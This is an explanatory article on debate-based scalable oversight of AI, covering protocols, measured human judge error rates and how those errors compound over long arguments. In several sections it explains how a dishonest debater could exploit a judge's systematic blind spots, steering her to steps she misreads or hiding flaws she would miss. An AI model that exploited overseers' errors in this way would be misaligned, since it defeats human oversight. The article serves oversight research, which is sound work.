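# Fallible judges in step-by-step verification: how checking errors compound and what limits them

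## What do step-by-step checking protocols ask of the judge?

Step-by-step verification is a way for a person with limited time or knowledge to check the work of someone more capable. This person, the judge, evaluates only one or a few small pieces of a long argument, and fixed rules turn her judgments into a verdict on the whole. The idea comes from theoretical computer science. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have developed it as an approach to *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems whose output is too long or too difficult for people to evaluate directly. The main theorems assume, among other things, that the judge evaluates each step she examines correctly. Under these assumptions, she can settle the outcome of a computation with millions of steps by examining a single one.

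The *judge* is the person who rules, or a model standing in for that person. A *step* is the smallest piece of an argument that the judge sees on its own. A *protocol* is the set of rules for who speaks, which steps the judge sees, and how her rulings determine the verdict.

### Interactive proofs

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the interactive proof in 1985. In it, an untrusted prover with great computing power exchanges messages with a verifier to convince it that a statement is true. The verifier has little computing power but follows the rules.

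In a standard illustration, a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look identical to him. The prover says that one is red and the other green. The verifier puts the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped. A prover who sees two colours can always answer correctly. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the verifier that the colours differ, even though he cannot see the difference himself.

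An interactive proof needs two guarantees. *Completeness* means that when the statement is true, a prover who follows the rules will convince the verifier with high probability. *Soundness* means that when the statement is false, no prover, even one who breaks the rules, will convince him except with small probability. Both guarantees depend on the verifier doing his small part correctly. A verifier who forgets whether he swapped the balls will sometimes reject an honest prover and sometimes accept a dishonest prover's guess.

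### Debate

In a debate, two provers argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a method for training AI systems. Two systems state their answers to a question, then take turns making short statements. A human reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues treat whether that holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

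Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument to a statement the judge can assess correctly, rather than listing everything there is to know about Alaska and Bali. The judge need not have been right at any earlier point.

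The theoretical case replaces the human with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only the questions it can compute itself. With one prover who supplies a solution, it can also settle questions whose solutions are easy to check, the class called NP. With a second prover who may reply, it can settle questions of the form "is there a move for Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, the result is good for Alice?" Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the question.

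If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. By a textbook theorem, every PSPACE question can be rewritten as a chain of alternating "there is" and "for every" clauses, followed by a formula that is easy to evaluate. The claimant, the debater who defends the claim, chooses a value for each "there is", and the critic, who attacks it, chooses a value for each "for every". The judge then evaluates the formula. If the original statement is true, the claimant can make the formula true whatever the critic chooses, and if it is false, the critic can make the formula false whatever the claimant chooses.

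The result assumes that both debaters find the best move every time, which may take unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge evaluates the final formula correctly. Irving and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusions that their theory models judges as "limited but free of error".

### Halving a computation

One protocol shows exactly where the judge must be free from error. Irving and colleagues sketched the protocol, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) sets it out in full with a proof.

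Suppose the claimant states the closing balance of a 1,024-entry ledger that keeps a running balance, and the critic disputes the figure. Both can add up the whole ledger, but the judge has time for only one addition. In each round, the claimant states the balance at the midpoint of the disputed stretch, and the critic picks the half he says contains the error.

Suppose the claimant's closing balance is £100 too high because at entry 700 she added £480 to £31,250, got £31,830, and carried the mistake forward. In the first round she states the balance after entry 512, which is correct, so the critic disputes the second half. In the second round she states the balance after entry 768, which is £100 too high, so he disputes entries 513 to 768. Each round halves the disputed stretch, from 512 entries after the first round to 256 after the second. After the tenth round only entry 700 is left,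 and the judge checks that one sum. A computation of a million steps would need twenty rounds.

In the general protocol, the running balance corresponds to the complete state of a computer at a given moment, and the last sum corresponds to a single transition from one state to the next. The judge also checks that each midpoint is a well-formed state.

The proof of soundness starts by assuming that the claim is false, meaning that correct steps from the agreed opening state do not lead to the stated end. Whatever midpoint the claimant names, at least one half must then be false, because the whole claim would be true if both halves were. An honest critic runs the computation, finds a false half and picks it. The same reasoning applies to that half, and so on until the false stretch is one step long. Up to this point, the proof relies only on logic and the critic's diligence. It then concludes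 that the judge rejects the step, which holds only if she recognises that the step is wrong.

Completeness concerns the honest claimant, who runs the computation once and always states the true midpoint. Whichever halves the critic picks, the last step is correct, and the judge accepts it as long as she recognises that it is correct.

The proof requires a judge who would be right about every step that either debater could bring to her, not just typical steps, because the debaters influence which step she checks. Ten choices between two halves are enough to reach any of the 1,024 entries, so a critic who attacks a true balance can steer the debate to any entry he chooses. If the judge would wrongly reject even one correct entry, he can win by choosing that one. A dishonest claimant has similar freedom in deciding where to put her mistake.

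Outside arithmetic, the last step may involve terms the judge doesn't know. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof several thousand pages long in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The dispute comes down to whether one statement about "free functors" follows from three others on which the debaters agree. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the inference is valid. Irving and colleagues worry, however, that a debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw. They also note that judges might make more mistakes if they see only a few statements of a long debate at a time.

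Later protocols reach the judge's final check in other ways. In a variant that Brown-Cohen and his co-authors also describe, the claimant writes out the whole computation and the critic points to one place in it for the judge to check. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a related protocol, in which the verifier settles the disputed claim and awards the debate to the side "whose position is correct". In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Li, Xun and colleagues have the claimant split a claim into sub-claims. The critic either chooses one to pursue or objects that the conclusion depends too delicately on the sub-claims. After a set number of levels, a human evaluates the remaining sub-claim. In each case, the formal guarantee assumes that the judge's final answer is dependable.

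### Human judgement as an oracle

Although a pocket calculator could replace the judge in the ledger example, the protocols are meant for work where no program can, such as drafting a contract, where a clause is right if competent people would judge it right. Theorists model such judgements as an *oracle*, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no in a single step. A computation can then include questions to the oracle among its steps. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate shares this model.

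Step-by-step checking protocols model the human judge as an oracle, a black box that answers questions, because we can record a person's answers even though nobody can write out human judgement as code. The model also makes the cost of supervision countable, since each of the verifier's calls to the oracle stands for a question to a paid human rater. This let Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of calls need not grow with the length of the computation. A theorem that holds for every oracle also holds for every judge, whatever her opinions. However, some famous theorems about interactive proofs fail once a black box is present, which is one reason this line of work turned to two competing provers.

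The word "oracle" is ambiguous, however. In most of these theorems, the oracle's answers *define* what is correct. The formal problem is to find what a given procedure would output if the oracle answered every question in it, so the oracle cannot be mistaken. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an informal account of the 2023 work, says that supervision succeeds if it creates the incentives that unlimited human judgement would have created. Its main example is a review of research on caffeine and learning, in which one step is to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Whether a flaw is "clear" is plausibly a matter of human judgement alone.

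Other questions have answers that do not depend on the judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large software change. The critic narrows the dispute to one library call, and then to which version of the library is running in production. The judge looks up the version number and may misread it, but her ruling does not change which version is installed.

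In the ledger example, suppose the judge would wrongly accept £31,830 as the sum at entry 700. If she had checked all 1,024 entries herself, she would have accepted the closing balance too. The debate reaches the same verdict as her own exhaustive check, as the theorem guarantees, but the balance is still £100 too high. For a question of fact, the theorem guarantees a true verdict only if the oracle's answer matches the fact. Even matters of pure judgement may need a similar premise if the standard is what a person would conclude after careful thought, because the protocol may collect an answer that the same person gave in a hurry.

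Both ideas can appear in a single paper. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) write that the correctness of a contract is "dictated by human judgment", and later that human judgment is "already error-prone". An answer can be wrong only by a standard outside the answer itself. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make this premise explicit in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a developer could argue that an AI system trained by debate is safe. One of its key assumptions is "good human input", meaning that human rulings reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions judges face.

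### Kinds of error

A judge can make two kinds of error. A *false pass* is accepting a wrong step or claim, as when a manager approves an expense form that charges for the same taxi twice. A *false rejection* is rejecting a correct one, as when a teacher marks a correct answer wrong because the pupil used an unfamiliar method. In the halving protocol, a false pass on the last step breaks soundness because the judge accepts a false claim, while a false rejection breaks completeness because an honest claimant loses.

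Errors also differ in whether they recur. A *random error* occurs by chance, independently each time someone asks the question. A proofreader who overlooks a doubled word on Monday might well catch it on Tuesday. A *systematic error* recurs whenever the same question comes up, and other judges often share it. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will mark "Canberra" wrong every time, and so will many other people. Both distinctions apply to any error, so a false pass, for instance, may be random or systematic.

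*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a research note from the UK AI Security Institute, represents both random and systematic errors by treating the human as a function that assigns each question a probability distribution over answers. A random error is a wrong answer drawn from a distribution that favours the right one, while a systematic error comes from a distribution that favours a wrong answer. The 2023 debate paper has a version for oracles whose answers vary at random, but it still defines correctness by the oracle's probabilities.

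Systematic errors have known psychological sources. Irving and colleagues were already concerned about belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in oversight. Debate adds a difficulty because the debaters have a motive to find such errors. In conference slides on their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed as future work the danger of debaters exploiting questions that human judges systematically get wrong.

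The paper left two versions of the problem open. In one, the oracle errs on an arbitrary set of questions of limited size, and in the other it errs on randomly chosen questions. Both involve systematic errors in the sense used here, because the oracle would give the same wrong answer each time it was asked the same question. In the arbitrary case, though, the wrong answers may be exactly the ones a dishonest debater needs.

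## How often do people misjudge a single step?

The halving protocol can fail if the judge misjudges just one step that a debater can steer her to, so it matters how often people get single steps wrong. Measured error rates vary widely. Programmers who checked short programs were wrong about 2% of the time, while clinicians who checked a language model's answers to difficult exam questions accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

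### Ought's film-review experiment

The most direct test comes from Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide intellectual work among people who each see only a small part of it. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues (2020) gave judges individual steps from short arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews.

For each review, an "expert" (an Ought employee who had read the whole text) wrote a claim that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built a *claim tree* to support it, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added rebuttals, which also had to be quotations. Each tree came in three versions. Depth 0 was the bare claim, depth 1 added quotations, and depth 2 put subclaims between the quotations and the claim. The main analysis covered 49 trees, 24 for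 true claims and 25 for false ones. At depth 2 they contained 207 steps, or about four per tree.

A judge saw one step, without the review or the rest of the tree, and estimated how likely the claim was if all its subclaims were true, or how likely a subclaim was given the quotations. At least four people judged each step. Ought then took a chosen percentile of their answers, counted the step as valid if that figure exceeded a threshold, and rejected the whole claim if any step was invalid. A low percentile gives more weight to sceptical judges. At the 25th percentile, for example, answers of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% become 17.5%.

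Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data. It looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true.

| Depth | A step is valid if | True claims accepted | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | False claims rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd percentile exceeds 59% | 2 | 23 | 0 | 26 | 55% |
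| 1 | 30th percentile exceeds 69% | 9 | 16 | 2 | 24 | 65% |
| 2 | 1st percentile exceeds 23% | 10 | 14 | 1 | 24 | 69% |

The first two rows include two trees that the depth-2 analysis leaves out. Without evidence, judges did no better than chance, so they were not guessing the answers from general knowledge. At depth 2 the procedure accepted only one false claim, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones. It was 69% accurate, while rejecting every claim unread would have been 51% accurate. With 49 trees, the sampling error is about 13 percentage points either way, and choosing the settings afterwards makes the result look better than it is. These data are not enough to tell whether depth 2 was really better than depth 1.

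Other settings gave quite different results for the same depth-2 judgments. In the table below, *precision* is the share of accepted claims that are true, and *recall* is the share of true claims accepted. The counts were calculated from the published rates.

| A step is valid if | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | False claims accepted (of 25) | True claims rejected (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
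| 1st percentile exceeds 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 1 | 15 |
| 25th percentile exceeds 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 8 | 12 |
| 50th percentile exceeds 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 4 | 18 |

The middle row has a small inconsistency. Ought reports nine false passes under this setting and lists nine trees, but the published precision and accuracy match eight false passes. With nine, both would be 0.57.

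The results depend heavily on the settings because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also leaned towards acceptance, with average ratings mostly above 50% even for claims the experts had written to be false. Still, the judges found some real weaknesses. At the 25th percentile, nine of the 25 false claims had a step rated below 25%, compared with one of the 24 true claims.

Ought plotted the individual ratings but gave no error rate per step. A rough estimate comes from the middle setting, under which half of the true claims survived. For a tree of about four steps, with independent errors, the panel would have to wrongly reject about 15% of sound steps to produce that result. This probably overstates the judges' own errors, because some of the rejected steps really were faulty.

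### Why the judges went wrong

Ought manually reviewed the wrong verdicts under the middle setting and often found more than one cause for the same tree. In eight of the nine false passes, judges didn't notice that key evidence was missing, and in eight, an individual step was still too complex. Ambiguous or figurative language contributed to three, and poorly chosen rebuttals to two. In three, the supposedly false claim was not clearly false.

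In one argument tree, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. None of them covered whether the political statement was what pleased the reviewer, though together they seemed to establish the claim. The reviewer was actually pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out the gap because no quotation from the review stated it.

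In another case, judges who found a false claim likely were arguably reasoning sensibly from misleading quotations. The claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the quotations referred to the characters as "kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review made clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but this evidence was scattered and hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal. More careful judges would not prevent this kind of false pass, though Ought thought that rebuttals in the critic's own words might help.

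Ought counted 12 false rejections. In six, the evidence was too indirect to fit into a small tree, as when a review conveys admiration over several paragraphs without stating it. In five, it was unclear whether the main claim was true. Mistakes by the people who built the trees contributed to eight of the 12, so the count does not measure judges' errors alone.

The same expert usually wrote both the claim and its supporting tree and knew the purpose of the experiment, which limits how far the results generalize. Some participants also judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgments that people reported as contaminated.

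### Experts checking sentences and programs

Specialists make fewer errors on single steps, at least where the right answer is clear. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides long answers with expert notes on their errors, for testing methods of oversight. It includes 452 arguments by language models about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. At least two specialists reviewed every sentence, nearly always independently, and marked any that seemed illogical, untrue or misleading.

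The extended version of *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports that for 890 of the 4,843 sentences (18%), one reviewer raised a problem that no other reviewer did. The researchers set these sentences aside and used the rest as an answer key. They also measured human performance on other material, including competition programs, arguments about whether those programs worked, and GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions. The table shows how often people passed flawed items, how often they rejected correct ones, and how often they described the same error as the reference expert when an item was flawed.

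| Material | False passes | False rejections | Same error identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 2% | 1% | not measured |
| Arguments about programs | 8% | 7% | 60% |
| Sentences on surgery | 10% | 9% | 85% |
| Sentences on Lojban | 13% | 1% | 87% |
| Sentences on law | 18% | 4% | 59% |
| Whole answers to medical questions | 56% | 8% | 34% |

The surgery figures are for a majority vote of three clinicians, while the Lojban and law figures are for one expert. All the sentence-level rates probably understate how often people misjudge sentences in ordinary use, because the answer key leaves out every sentence in which only one reviewer saw a problem, and those are presumably among the hardest to judge.

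Programs may be easy to check because people can test them. The programmers had to support each verdict with test cases rather than rely on how the code looked. The medical questions were much harder to check. The researchers chose them so that GPT-4 answered 80% incorrectly, and the clinicians, who reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question, had to assess long, plausible explanations. The 56% false-pass rate therefore applies to unusually difficult material, and to whole answers rather than single steps.

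Warning the clinicians about the model may also have affected their judgments. For the last 170 questions, the researchers told them that the model did poorly on questions of this sort. One clinician, who worked through the entire set, then agreed with the model in 58% of cases, down from 69%, and matched the official answer more often. The other clinicians' results hardly changed. This is weak evidence that the warning had an effect, because the questions before and after it were different.

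Judges can reject a flawed argument without finding its flaw. In the hardest test, the arguments reached the right verdict on a program through faulty reasoning, and experts identified the reference error in only 26% of them. The scoring may explain part of this low rate, because a language model decided whether an expert's description matched the reference, and an expert could have found a different real error.

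Results for people and models should be kept separate because they can differ widely. In the 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws*, the best model identified the reference error in 80% of flawed medical answers, while a clinician identified it in 34%. People and the best models did about equally well on Lojban and surgery. The published "expert baselines" for the mathematics and science questions came from a language model that had seen the correct solution, so they don't measure human skill.

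### Experts checking proofs

In mathematics, the available figures mostly show how often experts agree. For *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) had two specialists, each with a reference solution, independently assess 180 solutions that language models had written to university-level problems. The specialists agreed on whether a solution was acceptable in 89% of cases. But when both rejected a solution, they named the same first faulty step only 53% of the time, and chose steps at most one apart 77% of the time.

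This matters for protocols that narrow a dispute to one step, but it does not show that either specialist would have accepted the step the other called faulty if shown that step by itself. A proof can go wrong gradually, with an unjustified assumption in one line and a false conclusion in the next, and people may disagree about which line to blame.

Agreement on individual steps can be as high as on whole solutions. For *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of how language models handle familiar puzzles, three people labelled errors in single reasoning steps, and each pair agreed in 89% to 93% of cases. They had instructions to mark an error when in doubt, which would tend to produce false rejections.

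Agreement between judges gives only a lower estimate of their error rate, because judges who share a misconception can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose two judges each err with probability *e*, independently of each other, on a yes-or-no question. They disagree when exactly one of them errs, which has probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Under this assumption, the 11% disagreement in the study by Fang and colleagues corresponds to an error rate of about 6% for each judge, and the 18% disagreement over sentences in *FindTheFlaws* corresponds to about 10%.

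Later audits can expose errors of that sort. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a team translated 50 theorem statements from a leading journal into a formal language that a computer can check, and people reviewed the translations. AI systems then found real mistakes in 11 of the 50. Another seven translations were faithful, but the published theorem was false as stated because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. Human checking had missed the errors in both groups. Nobody reported how many faulty translations the reviewers had caught and corrected earlier, so their false-pass rate can't be calculated from the 11 they missed.

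### When the judge knows the AI's answer

People who check an AI system's work often know what it concluded and that it is usually right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues studied how people judge under those conditions. Participants judged whole answers, so the results are not error rates for single steps, but they show how errors can be biased in the same direction.

In the first study, described in full in the extended version of *Confirmation Bias*, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. On their own, participants were right 55% of the time. They then questioned GPT-3.5 about each problem and could revise their answer. The researchers had arranged each person's questions so that the model's initial answer was right on exactly three of the four.

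After talking to the model, participants were right 71% of the time, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by copying its initial answers. The half who had first read the model's arguments for both options scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but did not improve significantly more overall. In an exploratory analysis, the two-sided arguments helped when the model's initial answer was wrong.

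Participants erred far more often when the model's initial answer was wrong. Each participant faced one such question, and only 72 of the 192 got it right, so 63% failed to correct the error. Judging from the overall accuracy, they went wrong on only about 18% of the questions that the model had answered correctly. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model itself supported the right answer during the conversation, so those successes owed little to scrutiny.

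The second study gave people more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they rated two options, read an answer from GPT-4, and rated the options again. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final rating. Half the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. This group scored 73% and the other 74%, so the guidance brought no measurable benefit. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with guidance scored 72% and those without it 74%, a small but statistically significant difference. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid a bonus for correct answers and changed some of the instructions.

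In both groups, online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as confirmation. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That is plausible, but poor research questions may explain part of the effect, since even open-minded people will find few contradictions if they search in the wrong places. Domain experts judged that only 39% of the research questions accompanying GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

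Another ten participants worked without AI assistance and also averaged 73%. The group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, so their results cannot show that GPT-4's answers were useless. Scores in this group ranged from 50% to 90%, and its two best members outperformed all 106 people in the main study.

These results look much less encouraging than those of an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people talking to a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. They suggest that many participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This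 strategy combines the person's knowledge with the model's without any real checking, and its advantage shrinks as models come to know everything their judges know. The message counts are only suggestive, because harder questions may also lead to longer conversations. On a second test, about long stories that participants had no time to read in full, conversation length made no significant difference.

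### Size, direction and spread

Judges tend to be too lenient. In every row of the *FindTheFlaws* table, people passed flawed items more often than they rejected correct ones, though the gap is too small to mean much for surgery and arguments about programs. Ought's judges also leaned towards believing claims. One likely reason is that a judge needs to find something wrong before she rejects a step, and missing evidence is easy to overlook. The rule for combining judgments can reverse this tendency. Under Ought's strictest settings, the procedure rejected most true claims even though the individual judges were lenient.

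Errors also cluster on particular questions. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, the confidence people placed in the right answer varied about three times as much between questions as between participants (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 on a log-odds scale). Some of that variation arose because everyone saw the same wrong answers from GPT-4, but people also make the same errors as each other when they haven't been shown a wrong answer.

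Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people short everyday scenarios and asked them to choose the likelier of two endings. Participants made inferences rather than checking someone else's, but each item was about as small as a step can be. Accuracy averaged 71%, where guessing would give 50%, and ranged from 92% for ordinary changes of state to 58% for compass directions involving nearby objects. Small changes in wording made a large difference. Nearly everyone knew that soup on a stove gets warmer when someone turns the stove on, but people did much worse when the soup was on the table, where it would get colder. Most also chose wrongly when asked what happens to a wagon if someone sitting inside pushes on it.

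These mistakes appear to be partly random and partly systematic, so inattention does not explain all of them. In a second group of 70 people, Studdiford and Lupyan repeated questions that participants had got wrong, and people tended to make the same errors again. Participants also offered justifications for their wrong answers. The correlation between accuracy on the first and second attempts was 0.60, which still leaves room for chance.

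None of these figures measures how often judges err on steps that a dishonest debater has chosen because the judge is likely to get them wrong. Ought's experts wrote arguments for false claims, but they did not adapt them to particular judges. Most of the flaws in *FindTheFlaws* came from language models making ordinary mistakes or following instructions to insert an error. For its science questions, experts rewrote many of the flawed solutions to deceive non-experts, but the researchers published no human error rate for those questions.

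## How do small checking errors add up over a long argument?

If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps and checks every step of a correct hundred-step argument, she has a 63% chance of rejecting the argument. A protocol that shows her only one step can lower the risk to 1%, unless a dishonest debater can predict which steps she will misjudge.

### Checking every step

Suppose a judge wrongly rejects a correct step with probability *e* and accepts an argument only if every step passes. If her errors are independent, she accepts an argument of *n* correct steps with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so she rejects the correct argument about 63% of the time.

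The table shows how often she rejects a correct argument. The last two rows use the false-rejection rates of specialists who checked sentences on law and surgery for *FindTheFlaws*.

| Correct steps wrongly rejected | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which rejection is likelier than acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 693 steps |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 69 steps |
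| 4% | 34% | 98% | over 99.9% | 17 steps |
| 9% | 61% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 8 steps |

Errors are often not independent. A tired judge may make several in a row. Even then, the probability of at least one error is at most *n* × *e*, because the chance that any of several things happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. This is called the *union bound*. Aksu (2026) proves the product rule and the union bound in one lemma of *Odds Law*, a theory of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers. The lemma also shows that a chain of steps is never more reliable than its least reliable step.

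For ten steps at 1%, the union bound is 10%, close to the 9.6% that the product rule gives. For 100 steps, the union bound is 100%, which rules nothing out. The true figure could be as low as 1%, if the judge rejected everything on one day in a hundred and made no errors on the others. It could also be 100%, if she misjudged exactly one step in every argument. The bound is more useful for setting a target. Keeping the rate for each step below 0.05% keeps false rejections below 5% over 100 steps, however the errors are related.

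False passes do not add up in the same way. Suppose one of the 100 steps is wrong, and the judge misses the flaw with probability *p*. To accept the argument, she must miss the flaw and accept all 99 correct steps. If her errors are independent, the probability of this is *p*(1 − *e*)⁹⁹, which is never more than *p*, and the same limit holds for an argument of any length. With *p* at 10% and *e* at 1%, she accepts the flawed argument only 3.7% of the time. This is below 10% because she would probably reject at least one correct step by mistake.

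As arguments get longer, her acceptances therefore remain informative, but her rejections become nearly uninformative. Aksu shows that a checker's acceptance multiplies the odds that the work is correct by the chance that she accepts correct work divided by the chance that she accepts faulty work. When the alternative to a sound argument is one with a single flaw, this ratio is (1 − *e*)/*p* at any length, or about 10 in the example. In the same example, she is 90 times as likely to reject a wrong step as a correct one, but only about 1.5 times as likely to reject the flawed hundred-step argument as a sound one of the same length (96% against 63%).

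### Trees of claims

Many protocols split a claim into subclaims, then split those again. If each split produces *b* subclaims and there are *d* levels of splitting, the tree ends in *b*ᵈ small claims, called leaves. A judge who checks every leaf accepts a correct tree with probability (1 − *e*) raised to the power *b*ᵈ.

With three branches and an error rate of 1%, the risk of rejecting a correct tree grows as follows:

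| Levels of splitting | Leaves | Correct trees rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 | 9% |
| 3 | 27 | 24% |
| 4 | 81 | 56% |
| 5 | 243 | 91% |

These figures cover only the leaves. The judge may also have to decide whether each group of three subclaims establishes the claim above it. A four-level tree has 40 such inferences, which brings the total to 121 judgments and the risk to 70%.

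People split claims to make each piece easier to judge, so *e* should fall as the tree grows, but it may not fall fast enough. Replacing one judgment with three reduces false rejections only if the error rate drops to less than about a third of what it was, or a quarter if the judge must also check the inference. Suppose a judge would wrongly reject a correct claim 30% of the time if she saw it whole. Even with no errors on the inferences, she would have to misjudge fewer than 0.44% of the leaves for a four-level tree to do better. Splitting may still be worthwhile if it exposes flaws she would have missed in the whole claim, but it causes more false rejections unless her accuracy improves this much.

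The calculation also assumes that the claim fails if any leaf fails. Some arguments can tolerate a few wrong rulings, and the section on robust arguments covers them.

### Why checking one step is not always enough

Errors can build up in the halving protocol even though the judge makes one judgment rather than 1,024. Whether they do depends on whether they are random or systematic.

Suppose first that the judge's errors are random, and that she has a 1% chance of misjudging any correct step each time she checks it. A dishonest critic can choose which step of an honest claimant's argument she checks, but whichever he chooses, his chance of winning is 1%, whether the argument has 100 steps or a million.

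A critic can win more often if some steps are harder to judge than others. If the judge misjudges 90 of the steps 0.5% of the time and the other ten 5.5% of the time, her average error rate is 1%, but a critic who recognises the hard steps will choose one and win 5.5% of the time. For random errors, the relevant figure is therefore the error rate on the worst step the critic can find.

Now suppose the judge's errors are systematic. Each correct step has an independent 1% chance of being one she always misreads. An argument of 100 correct steps then has a 63% chance of containing at least one such step. If it does, a critic who knows which steps she misreads can steer the debate to one and win. She still judges only one step, but the critic has searched all 100 for one she misreads, so the risk of error is the same as if she had checked them all.

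| Who chooses what the judge checks in a correct 100-step argument | Risk with random errors | Risk with systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: she checks every step | 63% | 63% |
| A critic who cannot predict her errors | 1% | 1% |
| A critic who knows all her blind spots | 1% | 63% |

The table assumes that all steps are equally hard. Even if there is only one correct entry in a thousand that a judge always misreads, there is a 64% chance that the 1,024-entry ledger contains at least one such entry, which a dishonest critic can exploit.

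Even a critic who knows of only a tenth of the steps that the judge always misreads, and otherwise chooses blindly, wins about 10% of debates over correct 100-step arguments. He might learn of these steps from earlier debates, since Studdiford and Lupyan found that people tend to repeat their mistakes.

A dishonest claimant can also choose where to put a flaw, and benefits from having more places to choose from. If the judge checks every step, her chance of accepting a flaw in a given place does not grow with the length of the argument, but the chance that the claimant has a flaw available that she would miss does. Suppose that any one of 100 possible flaws would produce the claimant's false conclusion, and that each has an independent 2% chance of being one the judge would always miss. The chance that she would miss at least one of them is 87%. An honest critic can direct the debate to such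 a flaw, but the judge would still miss it.

The sections on systematic errors and robust arguments describe protocols that try to limit what a debater can gain from choosing the step.

### How much does the judge have to read?

A judge may also have to read more of a debate than its final step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) that a verifier must read to decide a debate correctly. These bits can come from the original question or from what the debaters have written.

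Their most useful bound for a fallible judge concerns circuits. A circuit is a computation made of gates, each of which takes two bits and returns one. An AND gate, for instance, returns 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The protocol has three stages:

1. The claimant, who says that the circuit's output is 0, writes down the value of every gate.
2. The critic either accepts the computation or points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. He may also point to the final gate if its value is 1.
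3. The verifier reads the location of that gate, its value and its two inputs, and checks whether they agree.

Specifying a location in a circuit of *s* gates takes log₂ *s* bits. The verifier reads three more bits for the gate and its inputs, so she needs at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. For a million gates that is about 23 bits, and doubling the circuit adds only one more.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that this logarithmic growth is unavoidable for any question whose answer depends on every bit of the input. A verifier who reads ℓ bits, choosing each location based on what she has read so far, can reach at most 2^ℓ different locations across all possible debates. She therefore needs to read about 20 bits if the input has a million bits and each can affect the answer. Allowing her to choose locations at random and be wrong a third of the time reduces this by at most about three bits.

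The theorem assumes that the judge reads each bit correctly. If she has an independent 1% chance of misreading each bit, the probability that she misreads at least one of 23 is 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%. Not every misreading changes the verdict, and the risk is quite different for the two debaters.

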